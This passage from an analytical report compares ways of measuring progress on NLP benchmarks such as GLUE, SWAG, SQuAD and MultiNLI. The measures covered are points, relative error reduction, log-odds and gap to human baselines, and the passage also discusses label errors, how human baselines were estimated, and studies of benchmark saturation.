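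XLNet's score of 88.4 is only 4.5 points above the earlier 83.9, but the rise removes 28% of the remaining distance to 100, the same share as BERT's step. Other entries may have reached the leaderboard in the six weeks between those two scores, so this isn't necessarily a single step. Even so, it makes BERT look less like an isolated event.

These percentages aren't true error reductions. The GLUE score includes correlations, so its distance from 100 is a shortfall rather than an error rate. The tasks with the lowest scores contribute most to this shortfall. CoLA and WNLI, two of the nine tasks, account for 42% of BERT's 19.5-point shortfall.

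It is therefore safer to calculate the reduction for each task separately and then compare. The table does this with the scores in the BERT paper.

| Task | GPT | BERT-large | Gain | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 87.4 | 92.7 | 5.3 | 42% |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 3.6 | 41% |
| MRPC | 82.3 | 89.3 | 7.0 | 40% |
| Sentence similarity | 80.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 | 33% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 70.1 | 14.1 | 32% |
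| CoLA | 45.4 | 60.5 | 15.1 | 28% |
| MultiNLI matched | 82.1 | 86.7 | 4.6 | 26% |
| Quora Question Pairs, F1 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 1.8 | 6% |

CoLA and RTE do not dominate the average relative error reduction as they did the average gain in points. BERT removed an average of 30% of the shortfall, with or without those two tasks. (MultiNLI's two test sections count separately, as in the BERT paper's average.) GPT removed an average of 14% of the ELMo system's shortfall, or 17% without CoLA and RTE. BERT's step is therefore still nearly twice as large as GPT's when the two tasks are left out, whereas in points the steps became nearly equal.

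This supports calling BERT a jump, but it relies heavily on MRPC, the news-paraphrase task, where GPT did worse than the ELMo system. Leaving MRPC out as well gives 22% for GPT and 29% for BERT, a much smaller difference.

### Log-odds

Relative error reduction has little to say about the bottom of the scale. A system that improves from 1% to 2% has doubled the number of items it gets right, but it has removed only 1% of its errors. Log-odds treats the two ends alike. If p is the share of items correct,

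log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Log-odds is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The steps from 1% to 2% and from 98% to 99% each add 0.70, while the step from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. An S-shaped record, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again near 100%, can become a straight line on this scale.

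For SWAG, the measures compare as follows (all the author's calculations).

| Step on SWAG | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe to ELMo (52.7 to 59.2) | 6.5 | 14% | 0.26 |
| ELMo to GPT (59.2 to 78.0) | 18.8 | 46% | 0.89 |
| GPT to BERT (78.0 to 86.3) | 8.3 | 38% | 0.57 |

GPT's step is the largest on every measure. It is 2.3 times BERT's in points and about 1.6 times in log-odds. BERT's step exceeds ELMo's by a much larger factor in log-odds than in points, because it started from a higher score. The ELMo system had 1.5 right answers for each wrong one, GPT had 3.5 and BERT had 6.3.

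The two measures are closely related. A gain in log-odds is the fall in the logarithm of the error rate plus the rise in the logarithm of the score. For GPT's step on SWAG, the fall is 0.62 and the rise is 0.28. Near 100%, the score can hardly rise further, so the gain in log-odds almost equals the fall in log error.

Log-odds has a weakness on multiple-choice tests, because guessing scores above 0 (25% on SWAG). Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as 0 changes the three gains to 0.36, 1.06 and 0.62 but keeps their order. The rescaling doesn't affect relative error reduction, since it multiplies the old and new error rates by the same number.

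The GLUE steps are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.23 in log-odds. These figures are rough because a GLUE score isn't a share of right answers. BERT's step is 1.9 times MT-DNN's in log-odds, which falls between the ratios of 2.3 in points and 1.6 in relative error reduction.

### Wrong labels as a limit on scores

Both measures assume that a perfect system would score 100, but it would score lower if some of the official answers were wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 30 of them have wrong labels. A system that answers every item correctly will score 97. If one system scores 94 and the next scores 95.5, the usual formula gives an error reduction of 25%. But 30 of the first system's 60 apparent errors were faults in the test, so the new system has removed 15 of the 30 real errors, or 50%.

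The corrected formula subtracts the irreducible error u, the percentage of items on which even a perfect system would lose marks:

corrected reduction = (new score − old score) / (100 − u − old score)

The formula also allows for lucky mistakes, where a system gives a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong label. On a yes/no test, let t be the system's true error rate and treat all the rates as proportions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, its apparent error rate is

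t(1 − u) + (1 − t)u = u + t(1 − 2u)

Subtracting u leaves a fixed multiple of the true error rate, and dividing the gain by the old error cancels the multiple. The assumption can fail if the training labels contain the same kind of mistake as the test labels, because a system can then learn the mistake. In the example above, any system that scores 98 must have agreed with at least 10 wrong labels, yet the uncorrected formula would count the rise from 97 to 98 as removing a third of the errors. Near the top, the measure can understate real progress and then give higher scores to systems that reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

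*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used machine-learning datasets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and people then checked them. In the same study, correcting or removing the bad labels left the relative rankings of systems unchanged, so wrong labels are probably a bigger problem for judging the size of a step than for judging which system is better.

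The evidence of questionable labels is more direct for SWAG. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, took the correct endings from real video captions and used a language model to write the wrong ones. A single crowdworker checked the endings for most items, so some questionable labels probably got through. They later sampled 100 questions that the ELMo system had answered wrongly and asked five workers to choose between the official answer and the system's. The workers preferred the official answer 94% of the time. The system got about 41% of all items wrong, so the other 6% suggests that around 2.5% of SWAG's labels are open to dispute (this report's estimate).

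With u set to 2.5, GPT's reduction on SWAG rises from 46% to 49%, and BERT's from 38% to 43%. The true figure could be higher. The sample couldn't reveal bad labels on questions that the system had answered "correctly", and workers who chose the official answer sometimes said that both endings seemed equally likely. On the other hand, some of the votes against the official answer were probably careless. Doubling u to 5 would give 53% for GPT and 49% for BERT, so the steps would become more alike, with GPT's still ahead. (Using the human score as the ceiling would have a larger effect, because people also make mistakes on items with correct labels.)

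Correcting for wrong labels matters most where systems already score above 90. If 3.3% of IMDb's labels were wrong, ULMFiT's 22% error reduction there would become 50%. The same correction can't be applied to DBpedia, where ULMFiT's apparent error rate is only 0.80%. Either DBpedia has far fewer wrong labels, or systems have learned to reproduce them. On SST-2, a label error rate of 3% would raise BERT's reduction from 25% to 45% and MT-DNN's from 14% to 33%. MT-DNN's reduction would then be about three-quarters the size of BERT's instead of about half.

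## Fraction of the gap to human performance closed

This metric measures a step against the distance to the human baseline. Relative error reduction uses the distance to 100 instead, but people don't come close to 100 on many language tests. On GLUE, the human baseline is usually 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman obtained from the majority votes of briefly trained crowdworkers.

People often confuse two versions of this measure, because both give a percentage "of the gap". The fraction of the gap closed counts everything since a fixed starting score, the floor:

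fraction of the gap closed = (score − floor) / (human baseline − floor)

The share of the remaining gap describes a single step and ignores whatever came before it:

share of the remaining gap = (new score − old score) / (human baseline − old score)

Suppose people score 90 on a test, and successive systems score 50, 70 and 80. Taking 50 as the floor, the rise to 70 closes half of the original 40-point gap. The rise to 80 closes a quarter of that original gap, but half of the 20 points that remained. Someone who reports that a new system "closed half the gap" could mean either step.

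### GLUE's steps under both formulas

The table uses the launch score of 70.0 as the floor and 87.1 as the human baseline, so the original gap is 17.1 points. The author calculated the percentages.

| System | GLUE score | Gap closed so far | Added by this step | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch baseline | 70.0 | 0% | | |
| GPT | 72.8 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| BERT | 80.5 | 61% | 45% | 54% |
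| MT-DNN | 83.9 | 81% | 20% | 52% |
| XLNet | 88.4 | 108% | 26% | 141% |

BERT alone closed 45% of the original gap, more than GPT and MT-DNN together, so it looks like a jump. But BERT's and MT-DNN's steps are almost the same size when each is measured as a share of the gap that remained before it.

The 45% figure adds no evidence for a jump beyond what absolute points already provide. Each step's gain is divided by the same gap, so the ratios between steps are the same as in points. The cumulative fraction is useful for comparing different tests, but not steps on one test.

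The fraction of the gap closed is calculated like relative error reduction, but with the human baseline of 87.1 in place of the maximum score of 100. Lowering the target raises the figures most for later steps. BERT's rises from 28% to 54%, while MT-DNN's rises from 17% to 52%, because MT-DNN started only 6.6 points below the baseline. Using the lower target makes sense if progress gets harder as systems approach human performance, but the GLUE scores show little sign of that. The best score went from 83.9 to 88.4 in about six weeks, passing the baseline. I would therefore give the similarity between BERT and MT-DNN on this measure less weight than their similarity in relative error reduction, where 100 is at least a real limit.

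### How the floor and the baseline affect the result

Let F be the fraction closed, f the floor and h the human baseline. For small changes,

- raising h by one point lowers F by about F / (h − f);
- raising f by one point lowers F by about (1 − F) / (h − f).

The choice of floor therefore affects the fraction most for early systems, while the choice of human baseline affects it most for late ones. Raising GLUE's floor to 71.0 would lower GPT's fraction from 16% to 11%, but MT-DNN's by only about one percentage point. Raising the human baseline to 88.1 would lower GPT's fraction by about one percentage point and MT-DNN's from 81% to 77%.

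The share of the remaining gap closed doesn't depend on the floor, except at the first step, where the floor is the old score. It is more sensitive to the human baseline. Raising the baseline by one point lowers a share q by about q divided by the gap, in points, before that step. With a baseline of 88.1, BERT's share would be 50% and MT-DNN's 45%. With 86.1, they would be 58% and 61%. MT-DNN's share is larger than BERT's if the baseline is below 86.6.

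When the remaining gap is small, luck can close a large percentage of it. On CoLA, GLUE's grammar task, BERT was 5.9 points below the human baseline, and MT-DNN gained 4.9 points, or 83% of the gap. Dodge and colleagues improved BERT's best published validation score on CoLA by 5.5 points just by changing random seeds, and a gain of that size would have closed 93% of the gap.

The share of the remaining gap closed stops making sense once a system has passed the human baseline. XLNet scored 1.3 points above the baseline, so a successor that gained another point would have closed −77% of the gap, and one that lost a point would have closed +77%.

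The cumulative fraction can still be interpreted above 100%, but it fails if the floor is already above the human score, as it is on Quora Question Pairs. GLUE's launch system scored 73.7 there, averaged across accuracy and F1, while the crowdworkers scored just under 70. BERT scored 80.7, an improvement of 7 points, but the formula gives −187%.

### Passing people on average

GLUE's gap is an average, so leads on some tasks cancel out deficits on others. The MT-DNN system of May 2019 was ahead of the crowdworkers on three tasks but 30.8 points behind them on WNLI, where it scored no better than a system that always gives the same answer. Without WNLI, by the author's calculation, MT-DNN scores 86.2 and the crowdworkers 85.9, so MT-DNN closes just over 100% of the gap that BERT had left, compared with 52% when WNLI is included.

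Several groups then used extra, automatically generated training data to raise accuracy on WNLI to 90.4, according to the SuperGLUE paper (Wang and colleagues). That improvement added 2.8 points to the GLUE score, closing most of the 3.2-point gap to human performance that remained in May. When systems "passed people" on GLUE therefore depended heavily on a task with fewer than 150 test items.

The result on SuperGLUE is just as uneven. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* cautions that DeBERTa's higher average doesn't mean it beat people on every task. It scored below people on five of the eight tasks, according to the scores in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), but its 9.1-point lead on MultiRC, a reading task, outweighed those deficits.

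*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* argues that the ranking of people and DeBERTa depends on the type of average, because the geometric mean puts people ahead by 88.7 to 87.6. Recalculating the averages suggests that the choice of tasks reverses the ranking instead. The paper's figures include two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out. With those tests included, people also lead on the ordinary average. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads even on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

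### Starting from chance

GLUE's floor of 70.0 comes from a launch system that already used ELMo, so it isn't a primitive starting point. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues compare GPT and BERT with a different ELMo system, which was trained separately for each task and scored 66.5. With that floor, GPT closes 31% of the gap and BERT another 37%, which looks much more like a staircase.

MultiNLI has a much lower floor, with guessing among its three answers scoring about 33.3, and a human baseline of 92.0. The first two systems below come from the GLUE paper by Wang and colleagues, and the author again calculated the percentages.

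| System | MultiNLI score | Closed from chance (33.3) | Closed from word vectors (56.0) | Closed from GLUE's launch system (74.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 56.0 | 39% | 0% | |
| GLUE launch system | 74.1 | 69% | 50% | 0% |
| Best system before GPT | 80.6 | 81% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT | 82.1 | 83% | 73% | 45% |
| BERT | 86.7 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| MT-DNN | 87.9 | 93% | 89% | 77% |

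BERT closed 26% of the gap to human performance when measured from the launch system, but only 8% when measured from chance. If the gap is measured from chance, researchers had closed four-fifths of it before GPT appeared, so all the gains of 2018 and 2019 look like the completion of mostly finished work. With either starting point, BERT closed 46% of the gap that remained after GPT.

Chance is the less arbitrary floor, because it doesn't depend on which system someone tested first. But measuring from chance counts a lot of easy progress. Averaging word vectors, which ignores word order, closes 39% of the gap between chance and human performance.

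### Charts that put every benchmark on one scale

Charts of AI progress often use a version of the cumulative fraction to show many benchmarks together. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted popular benchmarks with the first result at −1 and human performance at 0. The plotted value is

(score − human baseline) / (human baseline − first score)

which is the fraction of the gap closed, minus 1. With the scores used here, GLUE would start at −1 and pass through −0.84 (GPT), −0.39 (BERT) and −0.19 (MT-DNN) before XLNet took it to +0.08. Kiela and colleagues use the chart to argue that systems once needed decades to match people on a benchmark and now need only a few years.

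Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual survey of the field, uses a different scale. Its chart covers eleven benchmarks between 2012 and 2025 and shows each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, which makes zero the floor. On SuperGLUE, always giving the most common answer scores 47.1, which would appear as 52% of human performance.

GLUE isn't among the eleven benchmarks, but applying the same method to it shows how much a yearly chart can leave out. The 2018 point would be BERT, at 92%, and the 2019 point would be at least 101%. The chart would omit the launch system and GPT because BERT beat them within the same year. BERT would therefore be the first point, and the chart would show no jump to it.

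### Why newer benchmarks look steeper

On a chart like the one in *Dynabench*, a newer test can have a steeper line even when progress is no faster. Suppose people score 90 on two equally difficult tests, and systems improve by 5 points a year on both. If researchers release one test when the best system scores 40, systems take ten years to reach the human score. If they release the other when the best system scores 70, systems take four years. Both lines run from −1 at release to 0 at the human score, so the newer test's line is two and a half times as steep.

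The AI Index scale has the opposite bias, because it makes progress look steepest on benchmarks where scores start low. SuperGLUE's best launch baseline, a version of BERT with additional training, scored 71.5 against 89.8 for people, or 80% of the human level. Designers of newer tests aim for much lower starting scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best current models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark comes out. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, which is about three times the gap between SuperGLUE's launch baseline and the human score.

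Part of the acceleration is probably real. Researchers can now run a general pretrained network on a new test the day the test is released, whereas in 2013 they usually had to design a system for it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a chart in the International AI Safety Report, covering 1998 to 2024, that shows models quickly going from poor results to beating human experts on recent benchmarks. But the slope of a rescaled line depends on both the rate of progress and the choice of starting point, so separating the two requires the raw scores.

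The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast progress appears. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found 27 benchmarks on which at least one family of models had reached 80% accuracy and 25 on which none had. A chart limited to famous, beaten benchmarks would leave out many on which progress was slow.

Starting each line at the benchmark's launch baselines also leaves out earlier progress. When Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE, they ran a BERT-based system on the candidate tasks and dropped those that were too easy for it. Even on the remaining tasks, BERT without the additional training scored 69.0, which is 51% of the way from the constant-answer score to the human baseline.

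Counting from a benchmark's release date can also make the time taken to reach human performance look shorter. Kiela and colleagues write that GLUE saturated within a year, and a system did pass its human baseline only about 15 months after release. But MRPC, the news-paraphrase task in GLUE, dates from 2005, and systems took about 13 years from then to pass the crowdworkers on it.

### Large studies of saturation

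In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 language and computer-vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public database. They used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 curves of record results by shape. Each curve had at least five results spread over at least a year. Of the 1,079 curves, 460 (43%) resembled continuous growth, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed fairly flat before a late burst. Sudden rises are therefore common enough that one from BERT would not be unusual.

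Ott and colleagues considered measuring each step against a proper floor and ceiling, such as the score of a trivial method and that of human experts. Few benchmarks had both, so they used the first and last recorded results:

relative improvement = (new score − previous score) / (last score − first score)

They found mostly modest improvements in language processing until 2018, then a slight clustering of large ones around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language systems may have got a boost while benchmark scores still had room to rise.

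This is weak evidence of a jump in the field as a whole. The steps on any benchmark add up to 100% of its progress, so a benchmark with only two recorded steps always has one of at least 50%. Many language benchmarks were new in those years and had few results. A step's share of progress also changes whenever someone extends the record. BERT's step on GLUE is 55% of all progress if the data stop in May 2019 and 42% if they stop in July.

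Missing results also create a bias towards jumps, because two small steps look like one large step when the result between them is missing. Ott and colleagues estimate that their database holds about a third of all record-setting results. They base that estimate on 14 such results found in a sample of 365 papers, so the true share could plausibly be from 20% to just over 50% (the author's calculation).

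Fitting a curve to all the scores gives an estimated ceiling that can replace the human baseline. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits S-shaped curves and straight lines to the best scores on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. GLUE's early record is too short for this method. It has only four scores up to May 2019, and one of the S-shaped curves has four adjustable parameters, so even a close fit would not be evidence that progress was S-shaped.

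Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, also leave out human baselines, which they consider too often missing or inconsistent. Systems can also remain clearly different from one another after passing people. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score anyone has reached. To measure this, they divide the difference between the first- and fifth-placed systems by its estimated standard error, giving R, and calculate

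saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the systems are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The count of 29 depends on a generous allowance for noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items counts as having 100. If the top system on such a test scored 86.7 and the fifth scored 82.1, as BERT and GPT did on MultiNLI, the two would be statistically indistinguishable under this formula, by the author's calculation. With all 10,000 items counted, the difference is about nine times the noise. Using the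 full number of items keeps the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% of them remain in the same saturation category, out of the study's five.

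## How human baselines were estimated, and how they change the verdict

A benchmark's human baseline depends on choices about whom to test, how much to teach them, which items to use and how to combine their answers into one score. On GLUE, other equally defensible choices could have produced a baseline half a point above or below 87.1. A shift of about half a point would be enough to change which step closed the larger share of the remaining gap.

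### How Nangia and Bowman tested people on GLUE

Human scores already existed for some GLUE tasks, but researchers had collected them in very different ways. Nangia and Bowman therefore used the same procedure for all nine tasks, with crowdworkers from the Hybrid platform.

Each worker first read short instructions and labelled 20 random examples from the task's development set. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue, but this filter was weak because the platform let them change their answers after pressing a button that revealed the correct labels. For the main task, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random test items (145 for WNLI, nearly its whole test set) and had five workers label each one. Pay averaged $17 an hour for the main task and $7.60 during training.

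The human answer for each item was the majority label among the five collected. When two labels tied, as happened on about 2% of MultiNLI items, the human answer was whichever was more common in the development set. For sentence similarity, where the answer is a rating, it was the average of the five ratings. GLUE's organisers then scored the answers privately.

The table shows the results beside BERT's. Where a task has two measures, it gives both, in the order Nangia and Bowman use.

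| Task | People | BERT | People's lead | People's lead where all five workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| MRPC | 80.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 89.3 | −4.6 / −3.0 | 1.3 / 0.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 5.1 / 6.1 | 3.1 / 12.4 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 | −8.9 / −12.6 | −3.1 / −3.9 |
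| MultiNLI | 92.0 / 92.8 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 5.3 / 6.9 | 2.1 / 8.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 24.4 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 | 38.2 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 | 10.2 |

Two inference tasks, RTE and WNLI, account for 92% of the 6.6-point gap between BERT and human performance on GLUE. They are also the tasks with the least training data. On the other seven tasks, people led BERT by an average of only 0.6 points (both figures are the author's calculations).

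### Why people lost on three tasks

The crowdworkers scored lower than BERT on Quora Question Pairs, MRPC and QNLI. The gap on Quora Question Pairs was 12.6 points, but people are unlikely to be that much worse than BERT at recognising that two short questions mean the same. Nangia and Bowman, who found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the official labels, suggest that the workers didn't know what the dataset's makers counted as "the same".

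Their sample of the data makes this plausible. In one pair, the first question asks about affordable resorts in Goa and the second about affordable and safe beach resorts there. The pair is officially labeled as matching. In another, the first question asks which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education, and the second asks which countries offer Indian students free education. That pair is labeled as different. A person can hardly learn where the line falls from 20 examples, whereas BERT had about 364,000.

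To test the effect of training data, Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on smaller samples. On Quora Question Pairs, BERT scored 82.2 for accuracy and 61.0 for F1 with 5,000 examples, still above people, but fell below them with 1,000, at 77.8 and 55.8. It also scored below people on MRPC with 1,000 examples and on QNLI with 5,000. With at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE score was 68.5, lower than the launch baseline's 70.0 and more than 18 points behind people. Even 500 examples is 25 times as many as the workers saw, although the workers also had instructions and lifelong experience with English.

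If people had matched BERT on the three tasks where they scored lower, the human baseline would have been 88.8 (the author's calculation). The human score on QNLI comes from the original version of the test, while MT-DNN's comes from the revised version.

### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman tried to separate unclear instructions from difficult questions by looking only at items where all five workers gave the same label. On those items, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. The paper's text gives the increase as 3.1 points, but the figures in its table give 3.6.

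Vague instructions should lower people's scores but not those of BERT, which learned the labelling conventions from data, while inherently hard items should lower both. Removing the disputed items put people slightly ahead of BERT on MRPC, where they had trailed, and cut their deficit on Quora Question Pairs by about two-thirds. Both changes fit the explanation that unclear instructions had lowered people's scores.

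It is weaker evidence that the true gap was 10.2 points, because choosing items on which people agree also means choosing items that people find easy. Selecting the items on which five copies of BERT agreed would presumably raise BERT's score more than people's. We also can't replace 87.1 with 93.7 in the GLUE calculations, because the systems' scores of 72.8, 80.5 and 83.9 include the disputed items.

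### Crowdworkers and linguists on CoLA

On CoLA, the grammar task, the workers judged whether a sentence sounded as though a native speaker had said it, and their majority answers scored 66.4. Warstadt and colleagues, who made the dataset, had earlier reported 71.3 for the majority answers of five linguistics PhD students on 200 sentences. Nangia and Bowman attribute the difference to expertise and take it as a sign that their overall baseline is somewhat low.

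The explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. A Matthews correlation has a standard error of about 3.7 points on 500 sentences and 5.4 on 200, assuming about 70% of the sentences are grammatical. The difference between the two groups therefore has a standard error of around 6.6 points (the author's estimate), larger than the difference itself.

Replacing the crowdworkers' CoLA score with the linguists' raises the GLUE human baseline from 87.1 to 87.6. On CoLA itself, MT-DNN in May 2019 was 1.0 point behind the crowdworkers and 5.9 points behind the linguists.

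### The crossing point on GLUE

BERT and MT-DNN closed almost equal shares of the gap that each had left to close, 54% and 52%. How high must the human baseline be for BERT's share to be the larger one? Let BERT's gain be a, MT-DNN's gain b, and x the distance from BERT's score up to the human baseline. BERT then started a + x below people, and MT-DNN started x below them. The shares are equal when

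a / (a + x) = b / x, which gives x = ab / (a − b)

With gains of 7.7 and 3.4, x is 6.1, so the crossing point is 80.5 + 6.1 = 86.6. BERT's share is larger if the human baseline is above that point, and MT-DNN's is larger if it is below. The published baseline is only half a point above it. The next table shows the results for other baselines, all calculated for this report.

| Basis for the human baseline | Baseline | BERT's share | MT-DNN's share |
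|---|---|---|---|
| RTE score replaced by the average agreement in the original RTE papers | 86.5 | 56% | 57% |
| As published | 87.1 | 54% | 52% |
| CoLA score replaced by the linguists' | 87.6 | 52% | 48% |
| People credited with BERT's score on the three tasks they lost | 88.8 | 48% | 41% |

The first row needs explaining. RTE combines four older datasets, with reported annotator agreement rates of 80%, 89.2%, 87.8% and 97.02%. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but people have often used it as a stand-in for human performance. The unweighted average of the four rates is 88.5, well below the 93.6 that Nangia and Bowman measured. Using that average as the human score for RTE would have put the GLUE baseline just under the crossing point.

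Sampling error alone could do the same. If each task's items are treated as a random sample, the human baseline of 87.1 has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, which gives a 95% range of about 85.9 to 88.3. About two-thirds of the variance comes from CoLA and Quora Question Pairs. With the baseline at the bottom of that range, MT-DNN closed 63% of its gap and BERT 59%, but with the baseline at the top, they closed 44% and 50%. The range is this report's own rough estimate and covers only the choice of items. Using a different group of workers would add more variation.

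The true baseline for well-prepared people is probably above 86.6, because better instructions, more practice or more expert participants should each raise it. A higher baseline would make BERT's share larger.

The model scores are also uncertain. If GPT's makers had submitted the same answer for every WNLI example, BERT's gain would have been about 6.5 points and the crossing point would have been 87.6. MT-DNN would then be slightly ahead at the published human baseline.

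All of this matters only if MT-DNN's 3.4 points count as one step. They combine three submissions, which closed 33%, 23% and 6% of the gap that remained before each. If BERT is compared with only the largest of these, a gain of 2.2 points, the crossing point falls to 83.6, lower than any reasonable estimate of human performance on GLUE. This comparison is fairer because a jump means one result, and BERT's step is clearly larger in it. The rise to XLNet's 88.4, however, closed a larger share of its remaining gap than BERT did unless people would score above 99.5, although it too may combine more than one submission.

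### Four human scores for SQuAD 1.1

Writers on SQuAD have used at least four different figures for human F1, ranging from 80.7 to 91.2. That 10.5-point range is nearly twice the 6.0-point gap between a single ELMo system and a single BERT model.

The first two figures come from the paper that introduced the dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to every development and test question, then treated the second as the human's attempt and the others as the reference answers. This gave 86.8 on the test set and 90.5 on the development set. Both sets were scored the same way, so the method doesn't explain the 3.7-point difference.

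*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a rival reading test based on CNN articles, gives a further figure of 80.7 for SQuAD. To get a number comparable with their human result on NewsQA, the researchers asked four English speakers to answer 1,000 SQuAD development questions and compared the answers with the second group of crowdsourced responses in SQuAD. The same people scored 69.4 on NewsQA. The paper also quotes the 90.5 originally reported for SQuAD, which is sometimes mistaken for a second independent estimate.

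*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the human score on the SQuAD 1.1 test set as 91.2, and Devlin and colleagues copied the same figure from the leaderboard into the BERT paper. Neither paper explains why it is 4.4 points higher than the 2016 figure of 86.8. The 2016 figure is for version 1.0 of the data, so a change in the data or the reference answers may explain the difference.

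With the first simple statistical model's 51.0 as the floor, the four baselines give these results (the author's calculation):

| Human F1 | Questions | How it was obtained | Gap closed by ELMo (85.8) | Gap closed by BERT (91.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.8 | Test set, version 1.0 | Second answer against the others | 97% | 114% |
| 90.5 | Development set, version 1.0 | Second answer against the others | 88% | 103% |
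| 80.7 | 1,000 development questions | Four new readers against crowdsourced answers | 117% | 137% |
| 91.2 | Test set, version 1.1 | One person's answer to each question; reason for the rise unexplained | 87% | 101% |

(The systems' scores are for single models on the test set. ELMo's development score is 85.6, so using it in the two development rows would hardly change them.)

Depending on the row, ELMo either left an eighth of the gap to human performance or had already beaten people by a wide margin. The share of the remaining gap that a system closes varies even more with the human baseline. BERT's gain of 6.0 points over ELMo is 111% of the remaining gap if people score 91.2, and 600% if they score 86.8.

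The date at which systems passed people also depends on the human baseline. In late 2016, the best published model scored 77.8, either 12.7 or 2.9 points below people. The combined ELMo system of November 2017 scored 87.4, which beat the 2016 test figure for people but not the leaderboard's. Even by the leaderboard's figure, BERT wasn't the first system to pass people on SQuAD 1.1, because the best earlier ensemble had scored 91.7. Under the stricter exact-match rule, a published ensemble had already tied with people at 82.3 while still 2.7 points behind them on F1.

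Random variation in which questions were chosen can't explain a spread this wide. The standard error from that variation is at most about 0.35 points with 9,533 test questions and about 1.3 points with 1,000 (again the author's calculation). The estimation methods differ, and two features of SQuAD's scoring make the result sensitive to the method used.

The first is the number of reference answers. Each system answer is scored by its highest F1 against any reference, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. One of the human answers was scored as the human attempt, so it was compared with one fewer reference than the systems' answers were.

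The other feature is the exact boundary of an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people lost marks mostly by including or leaving out inessential words, as in the monsoon example, and seldom by disagreeing about the answer. People scored 95.4 on questions whose answer is a person's name but 82.4 on those whose answer is a verb phrase, where the boundaries are less obvious. A system trained on more than 87,000 questions can learn the crowdworkers' habits but four new readers can't, which probably explains much of the 80.7.

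SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions, has a more reliable human baseline. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer, choosing the shorter one in a tie. People scored 89.5 by this method. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that the older method, which used one person's answer per question, probably underestimates people. BERT scored 83.1 on version 2.0, closing 44% of the gap between the previous best system and people. The previous best system had already closed that gap on version 1.1. The headline results in the BERT abstract are therefore above the human baseline on version 1.1 and well below it on version 2.0, partly because the 2.0 questions are harder and partly because the baselines were estimated differently.

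### One hundred questions on SWAG

BERT scored 86.3 on SWAG, the test of plausible continuations. The BERT paper lists human scores of 85.0 for an expert and 88.0 for five annotators, so whether BERT beat humans on this test depends on which score is used as the baseline.

Both numbers come from the same 100 questions. *SWAG* reports that five crowdworkers and one "expert", the paper's first author, answered them. The expert and crowd scores differ by only three questions. Nangia and Bowman later wrote that BERT outperforms "individual expert human annotators" on SWAG, but one person's 85 correct answers are thin evidence for that claim.

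The standard error of a score p on n questions is √[p(1 − p) / n]. For 88 out of 100 it is 3.2 points, and for 85 it is 3.6. A standard 95% range for the five annotators runs from about 80 to 93, and one for the expert from about 77 to 91. BERT's score is inside both. Its own sampling error is only about 0.2 points, thanks to a test set of some 20,000 items, so nearly all the uncertainty is on the human side. To place BERT outside the annotators' range, with the scores unchanged, the makers of SWAG would have needed roughly 1,400 questions instead of 100. (These are all the author's calculations.)

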